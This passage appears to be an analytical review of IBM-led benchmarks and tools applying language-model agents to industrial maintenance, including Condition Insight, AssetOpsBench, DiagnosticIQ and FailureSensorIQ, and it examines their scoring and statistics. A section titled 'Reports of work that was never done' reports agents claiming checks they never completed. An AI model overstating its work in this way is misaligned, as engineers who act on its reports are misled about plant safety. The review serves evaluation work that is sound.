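Overrides can correct only some of the system's errors. People used Condition Insight to narrow down which machines to review, so an engineer would see a false warning. They would probably miss a false "Normal", which is also an example of automation bias, because nobody would have a reason to open the record.

### The time saved

Practitioners estimated that reviewing one machine by hand takes 5 minutes in the maintenance system, 10 in the building management system and another 10 to 15 in other monitoring software. That adds up to 25 to 30 minutes, which the paper rounds to "roughly 20–30". Condition Insight produces its summary in 15 to 30 seconds.

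The comparison is between a person's estimated time to gather the evidence and a machine's time to write a draft that someone still has to check. With checking included, the average time per machine is

0.5 + f × c minutes,

where f is the share of machines that a person checks and c is the length of each check. If engineers spend the full 25 minutes on the 30% of machines that the system flags, the average is 8 minutes. That is a saving of about two thirds, all of it from machines that nobody examines. If they instead spend 10 minutes on every machine, the average is 10.5 minutes.

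Either could be a worthwhile trade-off. According to O'Donncha and colleagues, companies regularly review only a small fraction of their equipment, so without a quick summary most machines would not be reviewed at all.

It is less clear how much of the saving comes from the language model. In the practitioners' estimates, most of the time goes on fetching records from different systems, and the code that builds the packet does that. An engineer shown only the packet, on a well-designed screen, might save nearly as much time. The researchers didn't test this. They do report that practitioners preferred explanations of "why" and "what next" to raw alerts, but an alert contains much less than a packet.

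### What the tests measured

In the main tests, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, an open-weight model released in 2025, wrote the summaries, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 graded them. The researchers varied the input and the prompt. The plain prompt listed the three verdicts without defining them, while the detailed prompt stated the rules.

| Input | Prompt | Unsupported claims | Specific claims | Agreement with the rules | Findings per machine |
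|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records | Plain | 21.4% | 20% | 68% | 5.0 |
| Work orders and machine details | Plain | 0.7% | 64% | 68% | 4.9 |
| Full packet | Plain | 0.3% | 66% | 70% | 4.9 |
| Work orders and machine details | Detailed | 0.2% | 68% | 89% | 3.2 |
| Full packet | Detailed | 0.8% | 71% | 91% | 3.3 |

The figures in the last row come from the version published in July 2026. The text of a March preprint by O'Donncha and colleagues has the same figures, 91% for agreement and 0.8% for unsupported claims, but its table has 89% and 0.2%. The difference hardly affects the result for agreement, but it determines whether the detailed prompt made the full-packet summaries slightly worse on unsupported claims (0.8%) or slightly better (0.2%). Either change is at most half a percentage point, and neither version says how many machines were tested, so it may be chance.

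Stating the rules in the prompt raised the model's agreement with them from about 70% to 90%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because with the plain prompt the model had to guess what the company meant by "Needs attention". Some of the 70% could also be luck, since the researchers don't report how the verdicts were distributed. If the rules put 70% of the test machines in one category, a model that always chose that category would score 70%.

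Even with the rules in the prompt, the model failed to follow them for about one machine in eleven. At that rate, it would mislabel roughly 135 of 1,500 machines, while a short program would apply the same rules without error. Newer models would probably do better, but the program would still be cheaper and easier to audit.

The number of findings is weaker evidence than the paper suggests. O'Donncha and colleagues cite it as a sign that the system is cautious when it has little evidence. But the plain prompt allowed at most five findings, and the model nearly always gave five. With the detailed prompt, which allowed seven, the model averaged 3.2 findings from work orders and machine details and 3.3 from the full packet, so the extra evidence made almost no difference.

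The packet had by far the largest effect. With the same plain prompt, unsupported claims fell from 21.4% with raw records to 0.3% with the full packet. This fits the trouble that models have with long runs of raw readings, but the scoring may exaggerate the gap. A claim counts as unsupported if nothing in the structured evidence backs it, and the judge's instructions refer only to the packet. A model that was given raw records instead might correctly mention a single reading that the code had left out of the packet, and the judge could mark the claim as unsupported. The score for specific claims has the same problem, since full marks require a link to evidence in the packet.

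The scoring is also lenient because the judge rates each claim from 1 to 3 and only a 1 counts as unsupported. A 2 covers claims that partly go beyond the data. For example, if the packet contains the vibration reading but nothing about grease, the sentence "Vibration has risen to 4.5 because the grease has broken down" could get a 2 and count as supported, even though the cause, which a technician would act on, is invented.

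A language model did all of this grading, and such judges make mistakes. When GPT-4.1 replaced Claude as the judge, the scores were higher but the pattern was the same. The main results also held when Mistral-Medium and Llama 4 Maverick wrote the summaries. The researchers also tested IBM's Granite model, but did not list it among the models for which these results held.

### Agreement with the rules and the state of the machine

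None of these rates measures whether a diagnosis is correct. The judge compares the model's claims with the packet, and the rules use evidence from the same records. Suppose the outer ring of the pump's bearing has cracked and the bearing is going to fail, but nobody has entered a vibration reading since the spring, and the last work order ends in "ok". The rules might produce "Normal", the model might agree, and the judge might find support for every claim.

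The criteria also mix the machine's condition with the maintenance backlog. An overdue inspection could put a sound pump under "Needs Attention". A planner may want to know about the missed inspection, but it is little evidence of the bearing's condition.

The company's own work orders could provide a better test. When the system names a fault, the technician who opens the machine could record whether it was there. Someone could also compare how often machines marked "Normal" and machines marked "Needs Attention" break down over the next three months. If the two rates were about the same, the verdicts would be no use for deciding what to inspect first. O'Donncha and colleagues report no such outcomes, although much of the necessary data should already be in the maintenance system that Condition Insight reads.

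The gap will matter more if the software starts to issue work orders. The deployment in the paper triggered no automatic actions, but IBM's announcement said the software would "soon" create or update orders with minimal user intervention. Open work orders are among the signals behind a "Needs Attention" verdict. If a false warning created an order, and the rules then counted that order as evidence, the order could keep the warning active until someone closed the job. To prevent this, the rules would have to ignore orders that the system had raised.

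## AssetOpsBench and agents that look up plant data

In Condition Insight, code selects the evidence before the model starts, so the model can't retrieve a record that the code left out. An agent can, because it queries the plant's databases itself. This lets an engineer ask questions that no developer planned for, but the agent may query the wrong machine or the wrong week. AssetOpsBench, a benchmark from a team led by IBM researchers, measures how well agents do this work. In the main experiment, Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models 141 requests about a data centre's cooling equipment. The best model completed about two thirds of them.

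### The records and the specialists

The equipment is four chillers, which cool water, and two air handlers, which use cold water to cool air. The records contain 2.3 million sensor readings, about 4,200 work orders from eleven years, and 53 FMEA entries. The researchers left in the gaps and flat stretches because real machines stand idle for long periods and technicians often write up a job well after doing it.

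Writing the requests took 18 months of work with reliability engineers. Each request comes with a description of what a correct answer must contain. Of the 141 requests, 99 need only one of four specialist agents, and 42 need several.

| Specialist | What it does |
|---|---|
| Sensor data | Lists sites, machines and sensors, and downloads readings |
| Failure modes | Lists the ways a machine can fail and the sensors that would show each one |
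| Time series | Forecasts readings and looks for anomalies, using a ready-made forecasting model |
| Work orders | Writes and runs code to analyse the maintenance history |

### A request with no forecast to give

In Scenario 507, the agent is asked how much energy Chiller 9 will use in the week of 27 April 2020. It has to find the chiller at the right site, work out that "energy consumption" corresponds to a sensor named "power input", and download the earlier readings. From 20 to 25 April, every reading is 0.0 because the chiller was off, so the correct answer is that the data can't support a forecast.

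An agent could easily miss this. A forecasting program given a row of zeros will probably predict more zeros, and an agent could pass them on after using every tool properly. Scenario 511 suggests that the prediction would also have been wrong. The task there is to forecast the following week, based on data from the week of 27 April, and the reference answer is a successful forecast, so the chiller was presumably running again by then. The two requests are worded almost identically, so an agent has to look at the readings to know which one it can answer.

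Requests like 507 are useful because an engineer notices a refusal at once but can't easily tell when a forecast is unsupported. *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents* (Chethan Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) makes such requests easier to produce. It extends AssetOpsBench to power transformers and presents a program in which a language model writes new requests and code checks them. The program can add "negative" requests that name a machine that doesn't exist, ask about a period with no data or provide too little evidence.

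### Deciding step by step or planning first

Patel and colleagues compared two ways of coordinating the specialists. In Agent-As-Tool, a supervisor agent picks a specialist, sends it a request in ordinary language, reads the reply and decides what to do next. In Plan-Execute, a planner writes out all the steps, usually fewer than five, before any specialist starts, and notes which steps depend on earlier ones. A reviewer checks the plan, other software carries it out, and a final component summarises the results.

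In scenario 507, the supervisor could download the readings, detect the zeros and stop. The planner would have scheduled the forecast before anyone had looked at the data. The summary might still mention the zeros, but only if the component that writes it interprets them correctly.

The table shows task completion for two of the seven models, both released in April 2025.

| Design | GPT-4.1 | Llama 4 Maverick |
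|---|---|---|
| Supervisor deciding step by step | 65% | 59% |
| The same, with clarifying questions allowed | not reported | 66% |
| Everything planned first | 38% | 46% |
| One agent with all the tools, no specialists | not reported | 27% |

GPT-4.1 took about half as many steps when it planned first, but on requests that needed several specialists its average time fell only from 218 to 180 seconds. With planning first, Llama 4 Maverick slowed from 137 to 377 seconds.

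When the researchers studied failed runs, they found that in about 10% of cases an agent should have asked for clarification and didn't, so they let specialists put questions to the supervisor. The gain from 59% to 66% is about ten more requests out of 141. With a sample that size, the sampling error on a score near 60% is about 4 percentage points, so the improvement is plausible but not certain. Llama's one-point lead over GPT-4.1 means little, especially as the researchers report no GPT-4.1 score with clarifying questions.

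The specialist's questions also go to the supervisor, which is another program, rather than to the engineer. If a request mentions "the chiller" and the plant has four, the supervisor may have no more information than the specialist about which one is meant. A working system would need to send some of these questions to the person who made the request.

Performance also depends heavily on including worked examples in the model's instructions. On 65 requests that needed a single specialist, GPT-4.1 scored about 80% with examples and 33% without them. A company with different equipment would probably have to write its own examples.

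### Reports of work that was never done

A person can work with an agent that fails on a third of requests if it admits the failures, but often it doesn't. Patel and colleagues automatically searched 881 step-by-step records of agent runs for new kinds of failure. They found 122 cases in which the agent overstated what it had completed and 160 in which it recovered badly from an error.

The paper gives the 122 overstatements as 23.8%. That implies a total of about 513, so the percentage seems to be a share of the newly found failures, not of all 881 runs. If no run counts twice, about 14% of the runs contained an overstatement. This figure covers all the models in the sample, and a better model may well overstate less.

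If the forecasting tool crashes but the agent still replies that it checked next week's load and found nothing unusual, the engineer has no reason to doubt it and will probably decide as if the check had happened. Keeping a human in the loop gives little protection here, because the engineer sees only the final message.

Ordinary code could catch many of these cases. The system already logs every tool call and whether it succeeded, so a short program could block any reply that mentions a forecast when the log contains no successful forecast call. This resembles the comparison of verdicts in Condition Insight. The program would not catch cases where the agent worked on the wrong chiller.

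### Metro compressors and a production system

Scores varied greatly when the researchers moved to other equipment. They wrote 15 requests about compressors on metro trains, and the agent completed four (26.7%). With so few requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 55%, but even its upper end is below GPT-4.1's score on the chillers.

By contrast, the agent's results were nearly perfect on 42 requests from a live system that assesses machine health from work orders. A domain expert confirmed that more than 90% of the answers were correct. The researchers don't explain the difference. One likely reason is that developers had already fitted the live system to a narrow set of questions, while the compressor data was new to the agents. Agents may therefore be less accurate when a company first uses them on a new type of machine.

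### How the researchers checked the grader

Llama 4 Maverick graded the runs. It received the request, the reference description, the agent's reasoning and its final answer, then judged whether the agent had completed the task, retrieved the right data and produced the right result. It graded each run five times, and the grades agreed about 97% of the time. This agreement only shows that the grader is consistent, since a biased grader can repeat the same wrong grade.

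To test its accuracy, the researchers had four experts grade 40 tasks. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. GPT-4.1, another candidate grader, matched the experts 69% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. Llama 4 Maverick did better, with kappas of 0.62 for task completion, 0.71 for the result and 0.79 for data retrieval. Task completion, the score people usually quote, has the weakest agreement of the three.

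This check seems to have had only one human grader per task, since the appendix lists 240 human judgements, which is 40 tasks times the six criteria on the form. If so, it can't show how often two experts would have disagreed. Llama 4 Maverick was also one of the seven models being compared, and it gave itself the 66% score that put it ahead of GPT-4.1. A model may favour answers written in its own style.

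In *PHMForge*, a related benchmark from Columbia University and IBM, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two experts and Claude Sonnet 4 rate 30 test scenarios for realism, difficulty and correctness. On a scale similar to kappa, agreement was 0.74 to 0.82 between the experts and 0.61 when the model was included. The model rated questions, not answers, so the result doesn't give an error rate for graders in general, but it suggests that a model is a poor judge of what an engineer would find realistic or hard.

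### Getting it right every time

An agent that completes 65% of requests will often fail when someone relies on it repeatedly. Patel and colleagues adopt a measure from τ-bench, an earlier benchmark for agents. It is called Pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on every one of k trials. If the trials are independent and each succeeds with probability p, it is simply

Pass^k = pᵏ.

For three trials at 65%, this gives 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65, or 27%.

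| Success on one trial | All of 3 | All of 5 | All of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 27% | 12% | 1% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

The 27% estimate is a good guide for an engineer who asks three unrelated questions. It can be too low when the agent repeats the same question, because some questions are easier than others. For example, if the agent always solves 65% of the questions and always fails the rest, it succeeds three times in a row on 65% of them, not 27%. In general, each question i has its own success rate pᵢ, and Pass^k is the average of pᵢᵏ. That average is never below the k-th power of the average success rate, so the true figure for three repeated trials is between 27% and 65%.

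If failures are random, the engineer can ask again and compare the answers, but if the agent fails the same questions every time, asking again repeats the mistake and makes it look better supported. The published AssetOpsBench results include only Pass^1, the success rate on a single trial, so they can't distinguish the two cases.

PHMForge reports three runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on five tasks about how long a battery cell would last. The model succeeded on all five tasks in every run when it could call calculation tools. When it had only retrieved text with equivalent information, it succeeded in all three runs on just one task. Five tasks are very few, but the result makes sense, since retrieval can find a formula or an old reading but doesn't do the calculation.

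### A competition with hidden requests

A high score may also reflect practice on the test. In late 2025, the AssetOpsBench team ran a competition in which participants improved either the planning or the execution of an agent that always used Llama 3 70B. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores on 11 public requests with those on 11 hidden ones. Only 11 of the 149 registered teams received a full ranking.

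Public and hidden rankings had a correlation of 0.69 for planning, so a good public score was some indication of a good hidden one. For execution, the correlation across 13 teams was −0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero. The public leader in execution scored 72.73% on the public evaluation and 45.45% on the hidden one.

These percentages come from only 11 requests, so each request is worth about nine points, and the leader went from eight correct to five. Through luck alone, a team with a true success rate of 60% would typically vary by 15 points from one set of 11 requests to another. The execution result may therefore mostly reflect a test too short to rank teams of similar ability. Whatever the explanation, a buyer couldn't have used the public ranking to choose an agent.

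Requests about work orders were the hardest in both sets, and the agents hallucinated in more than 73% of their attempts at them. In the main benchmark, Llama 3 70B completed only 7 of 36 work-order requests, although it did well on forecasting and anomaly detection.

The best execution entries mostly added checks and fallbacks around the model. The most common addition caught an error and let the software continue with partial results. A partial answer can still earn marks in a competition, but in a plant it could hide a missing reading unless the software also reports the error.

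The links between benchmark rankings and real maintenance are even weaker. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks should rank agents by how well their scores carry over to new conditions. They acknowledge that they have no data connecting any ranking to plant results, such as false alarms, incidents or how often operators override an agent's advice.

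### Scores for newer models

The main AssetOpsBench scores all come from models released by spring 2025. A July 2026 copy of the project page still lists seven models and marks the leaderboard as awaiting an update with the latest ones.

Patel and colleagues tested a few later models on planning alone, including GPT-5, which scored 0.544 and came ninth of eleven. This is weak evidence that GPT-5 plans badly, because the score measures how closely a plan resembles the reference text in wording and meaning, so a sound plan that takes a different approach loses marks. GPT-4.1 completed the most requests in the step-by-step design but came last there on a similar measure of word overlap.

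PHMForge is the closest substitute. Its 99 tasks cover bearings, motors, aircraft engines, batteries and other equipment, and agents can use 39 tools based on published engineering methods. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, completed 80.8% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, completed 64.6%. The tasks differ from those in AssetOpsBench, so the 80.8% doesn't show how far models have improved on the chiller requests. Models released since then probably do better on both sets of tasks.

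Much of the result depends on the tools, since Opus 4.6 completed only 25% of the tasks without them. Li and colleagues note that some reference answers come from the same methods as the tools, so an agent may score well by calling the expected tool even where that method would be inaccurate on a real machine. In most of the remaining failures, the agent made reasonable tool calls in the wrong order or stopped too early. Performance dropped on unfamiliar equipment, from 84.1% in the standard tests to 42.7% when the agent moved from bearings to motors without preparation.

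### Storing the records as a graph

Better organised data may help as much as a better model. To test this, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru converted the AssetOpsBench records into a knowledge graph, a database that stores items and the labelled links between them. For example, a link might show that a sensor monitors a chiller for overheating. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports their results on an earlier version of the benchmark, which had 139 requests.

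In the original system, a model counting a chiller's faults from 2019 may have to search many documents and add up the results. With the graph, the model writes a database query, and the database counts the faults. Models from the GPT-4 family passed 82–83% of the requests this way, compared with 65% for the original system.

That comparison mixes two ways of scoring. When the researchers applied IBM's criteria, with GPT-4o as the grader instead of Llama, GPT-4.1 scored 0.708 for task completion, compared with 0.65 in the original study. It scored 0.512 for retrieving the right data, compared with 0.77. They attribute the lower retrieval score to forecasting requests, which no database query can answer. GPT-4o passed 40% of one group of 20 requests that needed several specialists, largely for the same reason.

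The instructions also had a large effect. With the first version of them, the graph system passed 55% of requests, worse than the original. It reached 83% after the researchers added examples and described the database more accurately. They made these changes while testing on the same 139 requests, so some of the gain may not carry over to new ones. They didn't test an ordinary relational database with equally careful instructions. The graph database also appears to be their own company's product.

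The researchers got their highest figure, 99%, without a language model. They wrote rules that recognise each type of request and return an answer. For 53 of the 139 requests, the rules don't consult the graph but return answers the researchers wrote themselves. Such rules are impractical for unexpected questions, but a plant that gets the same twenty questions every week could reasonably use them, and each answer would take a fraction of a second.

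The graph can also store facts that a model supplies. For equipment missing from the records, such as electric motors, a language model wrote likely failure modes into the database, and the system answered from those. A model grader accepted 81.8% of 88 such answers. Each new entry is labeled as model-written. Without that label, a hallucination would look like any other plant record, and a later agent could cite it as evidence.

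### Follow-up questions

The original benchmark treats each request as independent, but an engineer who learns that a chiller is drawing too much power will usually ask when the problem began and whether anyone has worked on the chiller since. In *Towards Multi-Turn Dialog Systems for Industrial Asset Operations and Maintenance*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built a supervisor agent with specialist agents for such conversations. Each specialist saves its result with the machine's identifier, the period covered and the tools it used. Before calling a tool, the supervisor checks whether a saved result already answers the question.

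The supervisor agent's average task-completion score was 0.850, compared with 0.617 for an agent that planned everything first, as graded by a language model. The supervisor's advantage was largest on tasks with several connected steps, while planning first did better on simple lookups. This fits the original finding that a fixed plan causes trouble when later steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

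The researchers also timed 16 conversations. The supervisor finished them in 65 minutes instead of 84, but used about 30% more tokens. After the opening question, its replies came about four times as fast because much of the data was already there.

Reusing a saved result is risky because it may be out of date or answer a different request. A vibration reading, for example, may be an hour old when the engineer asks how the pump is doing now. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* describes a different system that stored answers and reused them for similar requests. About a quarter of its decisions to reuse an answer were wrong, often because two requests had nearly the same wording but concerned different machines. An engineer asking about Chiller 6 could receive the figures for Chiller 9. The results that Li and colleagues save already include the machine and the period, so the software could print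 both next to every answer to help the engineer notice such mistakes.

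## DiagnosticIQ and the choice of repair when an alarm rule fires

Many buildings and plants detect faults without a language model. An engineer writes a rule, such as "the chiller is off but drawing more than 5 kilowatts", and software raises an alert when the readings have matched it for long enough. A technician then has to decide what to inspect or repair. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can help with that decision. Each question includes the relevant readings, so the model doesn't have to search for them as it does in AssetOpsBench.

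### From rule to question

The 118 rules come from Smarter Buildings, a programme that started in 2011 with 18 rules, mostly for air handlers. A team of ten experts expanded and corrected them over seven years of use. Each rule gives the conditions, how long they must last, and several causes or actions for the technician to check. The rules now cover 16 types of equipment, but 58% of the questions are about air handlers.

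A program turns the 118 rules into 6,690 multiple-choice questions. It first separates the ways a rule can fire. A rule of the form "(A or B) and C" fires on A with C or on B with C, so it yields two sets of conditions. For each set, the program takes one of the rule's listed actions as the right answer and adds wrong options from other rules. In 22.6% of the questions, the model instead has to find the action that doesn't belong to the rule.

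In one of them, a chiller's run status is 0, meaning off, and its power input has been above 5 kilowatts for three hours. The model has to say what could explain this:

- Excessive cooling
- Could be oil heater
- Filters clogged
- Excess equipment is on

The answer is the oil heater, which keeps the chiller's oil ready for a safe start while the machine is idle. Mistral Large chose it, and an expert gave its explanation 10 out of 10. The expert liked the hint that the fourth option might also be right, since a heater is an extra component that is on. The item also shows that the right response to an alarm may be to leave the machine alone.

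### Three models within one point

De Silva and colleagues tested 29 language models. Their main score gives each of the 16 equipment types equal weight, so that air handlers don't dominate it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.6%, GPT-5.4 73.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 72.7%.

The researchers also calculated Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. Here a model "wins" a question if it answers correctly and its opponent doesn't. Claude Opus 4.6 was about 30 points ahead of the next model, which corresponds to a winning probability of

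1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−30/400)) = 0.54.

So it would win about 54 of every 100 questions on which exactly one of the two models was right.

Even this small lead may be due to chance. Each rule supplies about 44 of the questions that ask for the right action, and a model that understands a rule tends to get most of them right. When De Silva and colleagues compared the top two models rule by rule, the p-value was 0.51, so a gap at least that large would appear about half the time between equally good models.

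DiagnosticIQ estimates that the 5,180 questions of this type carry as much information as about 130 independent ones. That is probably too low, because its rule-level confidence intervals are 3.2 times as wide as the ordinary ones. Interval width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so this implies 5,180 ÷ 3.2², or about 500 independent questions. Either number is too small to distinguish the top models.

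For a company that keeps its data on site, the more useful result may be that Qwen3.6-35B, a fairly small open-weight model, scored 69.9%.

### More wrong options

A harder version of the test, DiagnosticIQ Pro, has ten options per question instead of four. The program takes the extra options from rules similar to the one the question is about, so they are also more plausible.

| Model | Four options | Ten options | Relative change |
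|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 59.8% | −19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 59.2% | −19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.7% | −21% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 69.9% | 55.6% | −20% |
| o1 | 65.4% | 24.8% | −62% |
| Text similarity alone | 52.7% | 38.9% | −26% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.4% | 32.8% | +8% |

Some of the loss occurs because a random guess is less likely to be right with ten options than with four. Suppose Claude Opus 4.6 can identify the correct answer for a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest. With four options, k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.736, so k is about 0.65. With ten options, the same k would give a score of 0.65 + 0.35/10, or about 68%. The lower chance of guessing correctly therefore accounts for roughly 5 of the 14 points lost, and the more plausible options probably account for most of the rest.

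The collapse of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, has another likely cause. The instructions call for "the correct option(s)" and don't mention that only one is right, and o1 chose an average of 2.6 options per question. A technician might find a short list of options acceptable, but the scoring counts it as a failure. GPT-OSS-120B, from the model family used to write the summaries in IBM's main tests of Condition Insight, scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. That may reflect trouble with the answer format more than a lack of knowledge.

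A text-similarity method that picks the option whose embedding is closest to the question's beat about half of the language models when there were ten options. The best models seem to use more than shared words, though. When the researchers replaced words that appeared in both the conditions and a single option, the four leading models lost only about 2 points.

Accuracy also varies widely between types of machine, which the average doesn't show. With ten options, Claude Opus 4.6 scored below 35% on pumps, though the benchmark has only five pump rules.

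### Reversing the condition

The most revealing test swaps every "greater than" and "less than" in a rule and adds "None of the above" to the options. The chiller question would then describe a machine that is off and drawing less than 5 kilowatts. The alarm condition no longer holds, so the researchers count only "None of the above" as correct.

| Model | Score on the original questions | Chose the original answer after reversal | Chose "None of the above" |
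|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 63.4% | 20.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 61.4% | 50.2% | 15.5% |
| Mistral Small | 60.2% | 48.8% | 16.6% |

The first column differs from the earlier scores because it counts every question equally. De Silva and colleagues later extended the test to eight models. No model chose "None of the above" more than 24.0% of the time, and five gave the old answer to at least 48% of the questions.

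A technician needs advice about one particular machine. If a model names the oil heater whether the chiller draws too much power or very little, its diagnosis doesn't depend on the reading. It has recalled the usual cause for that kind of rule. It could still write a convincing explanation, and experiments are needed to find out whether a person would notice the problem.

All three models seem about equally insensitive to the reversal, since dividing the second column by the first gives 81 to 82% for each. De Silva and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be "more confidently wrong" because Claude Opus 4.6 kept the original answer most often, but Opus also had the most correct answers to keep.

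The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers checked the altered questions by hand, but an idle chiller drawing 2 kilowatts could well have its oil heater on, so the old answer is still reasonable. They also report no scores for the original conditions with "None of the above" added, which would show how often models choose that option anyway. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) describes a more careful design for a related problem. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, receive a correct or incorrect outside diagnosis of a bearing. Repeated runs of the same case help separate the effect of bad advice from ordinary variation.

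### What the questions leave out

In a plant, reversed conditions would never reach the model, because the rule software checks the readings first and raises no alert when they are normal. This makes the failure less dangerous than it looks from the percentages.

The readings still matter after the alert, because the same rule can fire for several reasons. Suppose an air handler's cooling valve is fully open but the air is still too warm. The valve may be stuck, or the chilled water may be too warm, and the water temperature would help distinguish the two. A model that makes little use of the readings will tend to name the more common cause every time.

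DiagnosticIQ measures whether a model knows which actions go with an alarm rule, not which of them is the right repair when the rule fires. Any action on the rule's own list counts as correct, and the wrong options come from other rules, so a short program that looked up the rule's list would get every original question right. That knowledge is most useful for a new rule whose list nobody has written yet. On 11 such rules, each with ten candidate actions, Mistral Large put the right one first 41.7% of the time, or 58.3% after seeing one worked example.

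Fixed options can also leave out the correct diagnosis. In one question, a pump's variable-frequency drive, which sets the motor's speed, stays at its daily average although the pressure is more than 4 psi from its target. Mistral Large chose a fault in the pressure sensors, the most plausible of the four options. An expert rated its explanation 2 out of 10, because the rule is meant to detect a drive that should be changing speed but isn't. The expert suspected that someone had left the drive in manual mode or that the control system had failed, but the options included neither.

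The estimated savings call for similar caution. De Silva and colleagues credit Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers with $3.13–4.82 million in savings by adding up the amounts that experts had attached to each rule, but no technician acted on the answers. The paper describes the sum as covering questions in one place and rules in another. Adding by question would count the same saving dozens of times.

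### What nine practitioners scored

Nine engineering practitioners answered 40 of the questions without reference material. They averaged 45.0%, with individual scores from 25.0% to 67.5%. The 29 models averaged 56.0% on the same questions, and the best scored 80.0%. But with only 40 questions, no model was significantly better than the best person.

None of the nine practitioners held the specialist certifications that the rule authors had, so De Silva and colleagues claim only that leading models outperform practitioners like these. Even that comparison depends on the answer key. All nine missed the same 12 of the 40 questions, although the rule authors had labelled those 12 entry-level. If all nine had guessed among four options, the chance of everyone missing a given question would be 0.75⁹, or 7.5%, and they would all have missed about 3 of the 40.

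The researchers conclude that the questions need specialist knowledge. Some of the answers marked correct may also reflect the habits of the people who wrote the rules, such as which of two plausible causes they chose to list. The four people who reported experience with air handlers or chillers scored 41.9%, slightly below average, which fits either explanation. Giving the same quiz to certified specialists who had not written the rules could show which explanation is right.

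A disputed answer key might also help explain why scores have risen slowly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 70.6%, only 3 points below the leader a year later. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.8%.

### Which sensor reveals which failure

A technician who suspects a fault needs to know which measurement would confirm it. *FailureSensorIQ* (Constantinides, Patel and colleagues, 2025), an earlier IBM benchmark, tests this knowledge. It is based on tables in international standards for ten types of machine. Each row is a failure, each column is a measurement, and a tick means the measurement can reveal the failure. A program turned the ticks into 2,667 questions with one right answer each.

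One question is about which sensor can indicate a blocked fuel filter in a piston engine. The options are air flow, exhaust pressure, cylinder pressure, engine temperature and output power. OpenAI's o1 reasoned that less fuel means weaker combustion and chose cylinder pressure and output power. The table's answer is exhaust pressure. Many engineers would probably accept a loss of power as a symptom too, so the question partly tests recall of the table.

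The best model, o1, scored 60.4%. Three reliability engineers averaged about 60% on a sample of 80 questions, excluding those they answered with "don't know". Counting those answers as wrong lowers their average to about 56%. An industrial data scientist scored 20.6% on one half of the quiz and 43.2% on the other.

Rewording the questions and changing the option labels reduced o1's score to 49.8%. This weakness may depend on how software presents the question, since *Transduction is All You Need for Structured Data Workflows* (2025) reports that results stayed stable under the same kinds of changes when the prompts were structured.

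The ten-option version of FailureSensorIQ is harder to trust. On that version, o1 scored 5.7%, below the 10% expected from a single random guess, because it selected 3.7 options on average. Its selections included the right answer 41% of the time, slightly more than the 37% expected from random sets of that size. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini had almost identical figures. When such different models all perform near chance, an error in the test is at least as likely as a shared gap in knowledge.

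### Retrieval compared with fine-tuning

A company can supply missing failure knowledge by letting a language model look it up or by training the model on it. Searching general sources helped little on FailureSensorIQ. When Constantinides and colleagues let five Llama models search Wikipedia and research papers, only one improved, and Llama 4 Maverick's score fell from 55.8% to 48.4%.

Damarla and Zhu used a more relevant source, a collection of 2,133 solved questions from the benchmark itself. Their retrieval method needs no language model to write an answer. To find the best sensor for a rotor-winding fault in an electric motor, it considers each option separately. For "current", it finds the two most similar records in which the option was right and the two most similar in which it was wrong, then calculates

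score = average similarity to the right records − 0.75 × average similarity to the wrong ones.

In a made-up example where the similarities are 0.9 and 0.7 for the right records and 0.4 and 0.2 for the wrong ones, the score is 0.8 − 0.75 × 0.3, or 0.575. The option with the highest score is selected.

| Method | Original questions | After simple alterations | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
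| Retrieval alone | 73.4% | 29.2% | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained on the task | 55.4% | 15.2% | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a few examples | 54.5% | 19.5% | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning | 88.0% | 43.1% | 0.25 |

Fine-tuning clearly outperformed the other method, but both had an advantage they would lack on unfamiliar equipment. The researchers split the questions at random, so a training question and a test question could be based on the same tick in the same table. Holding back all the questions about one type of machine, such as pumps, would have been a fairer test of what the model could apply to new equipment.

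Retrieval selects an option by its text, so shuffling the options or changing their letters shouldn't affect its score. Yet its score fell to 29.2% on the altered questions, close to chance on the original ones. Added wrong options or an error in the altered set could explain this. The fine-tuned model may therefore be less fragile than its drop suggests.

For a plant that already has a good failure table, a direct lookup is better than either method. It shows the engineer the row it used, and a correction to the table takes effect at once, whereas a fine-tuned model needs more training. A language model is more useful for matching a technician's loose description to the right row. *IndustryAssetEQA* (2026) combines the two by tying a model's answers to a graph of failure modes. This raised accuracy on counterfactual questions, which ask what would happen if something were different, by up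 to 47 percentage points over a language model alone. Experts found severe overclaims in 2% of its answers, compared with 28% for the language model alone.

### Results from newer models

Published results for both benchmarks come from older models. The newest models tested on DiagnosticIQ date from early 2026, and o3-mini and o1 lead the *FailureSensorIQ leaderboard*.

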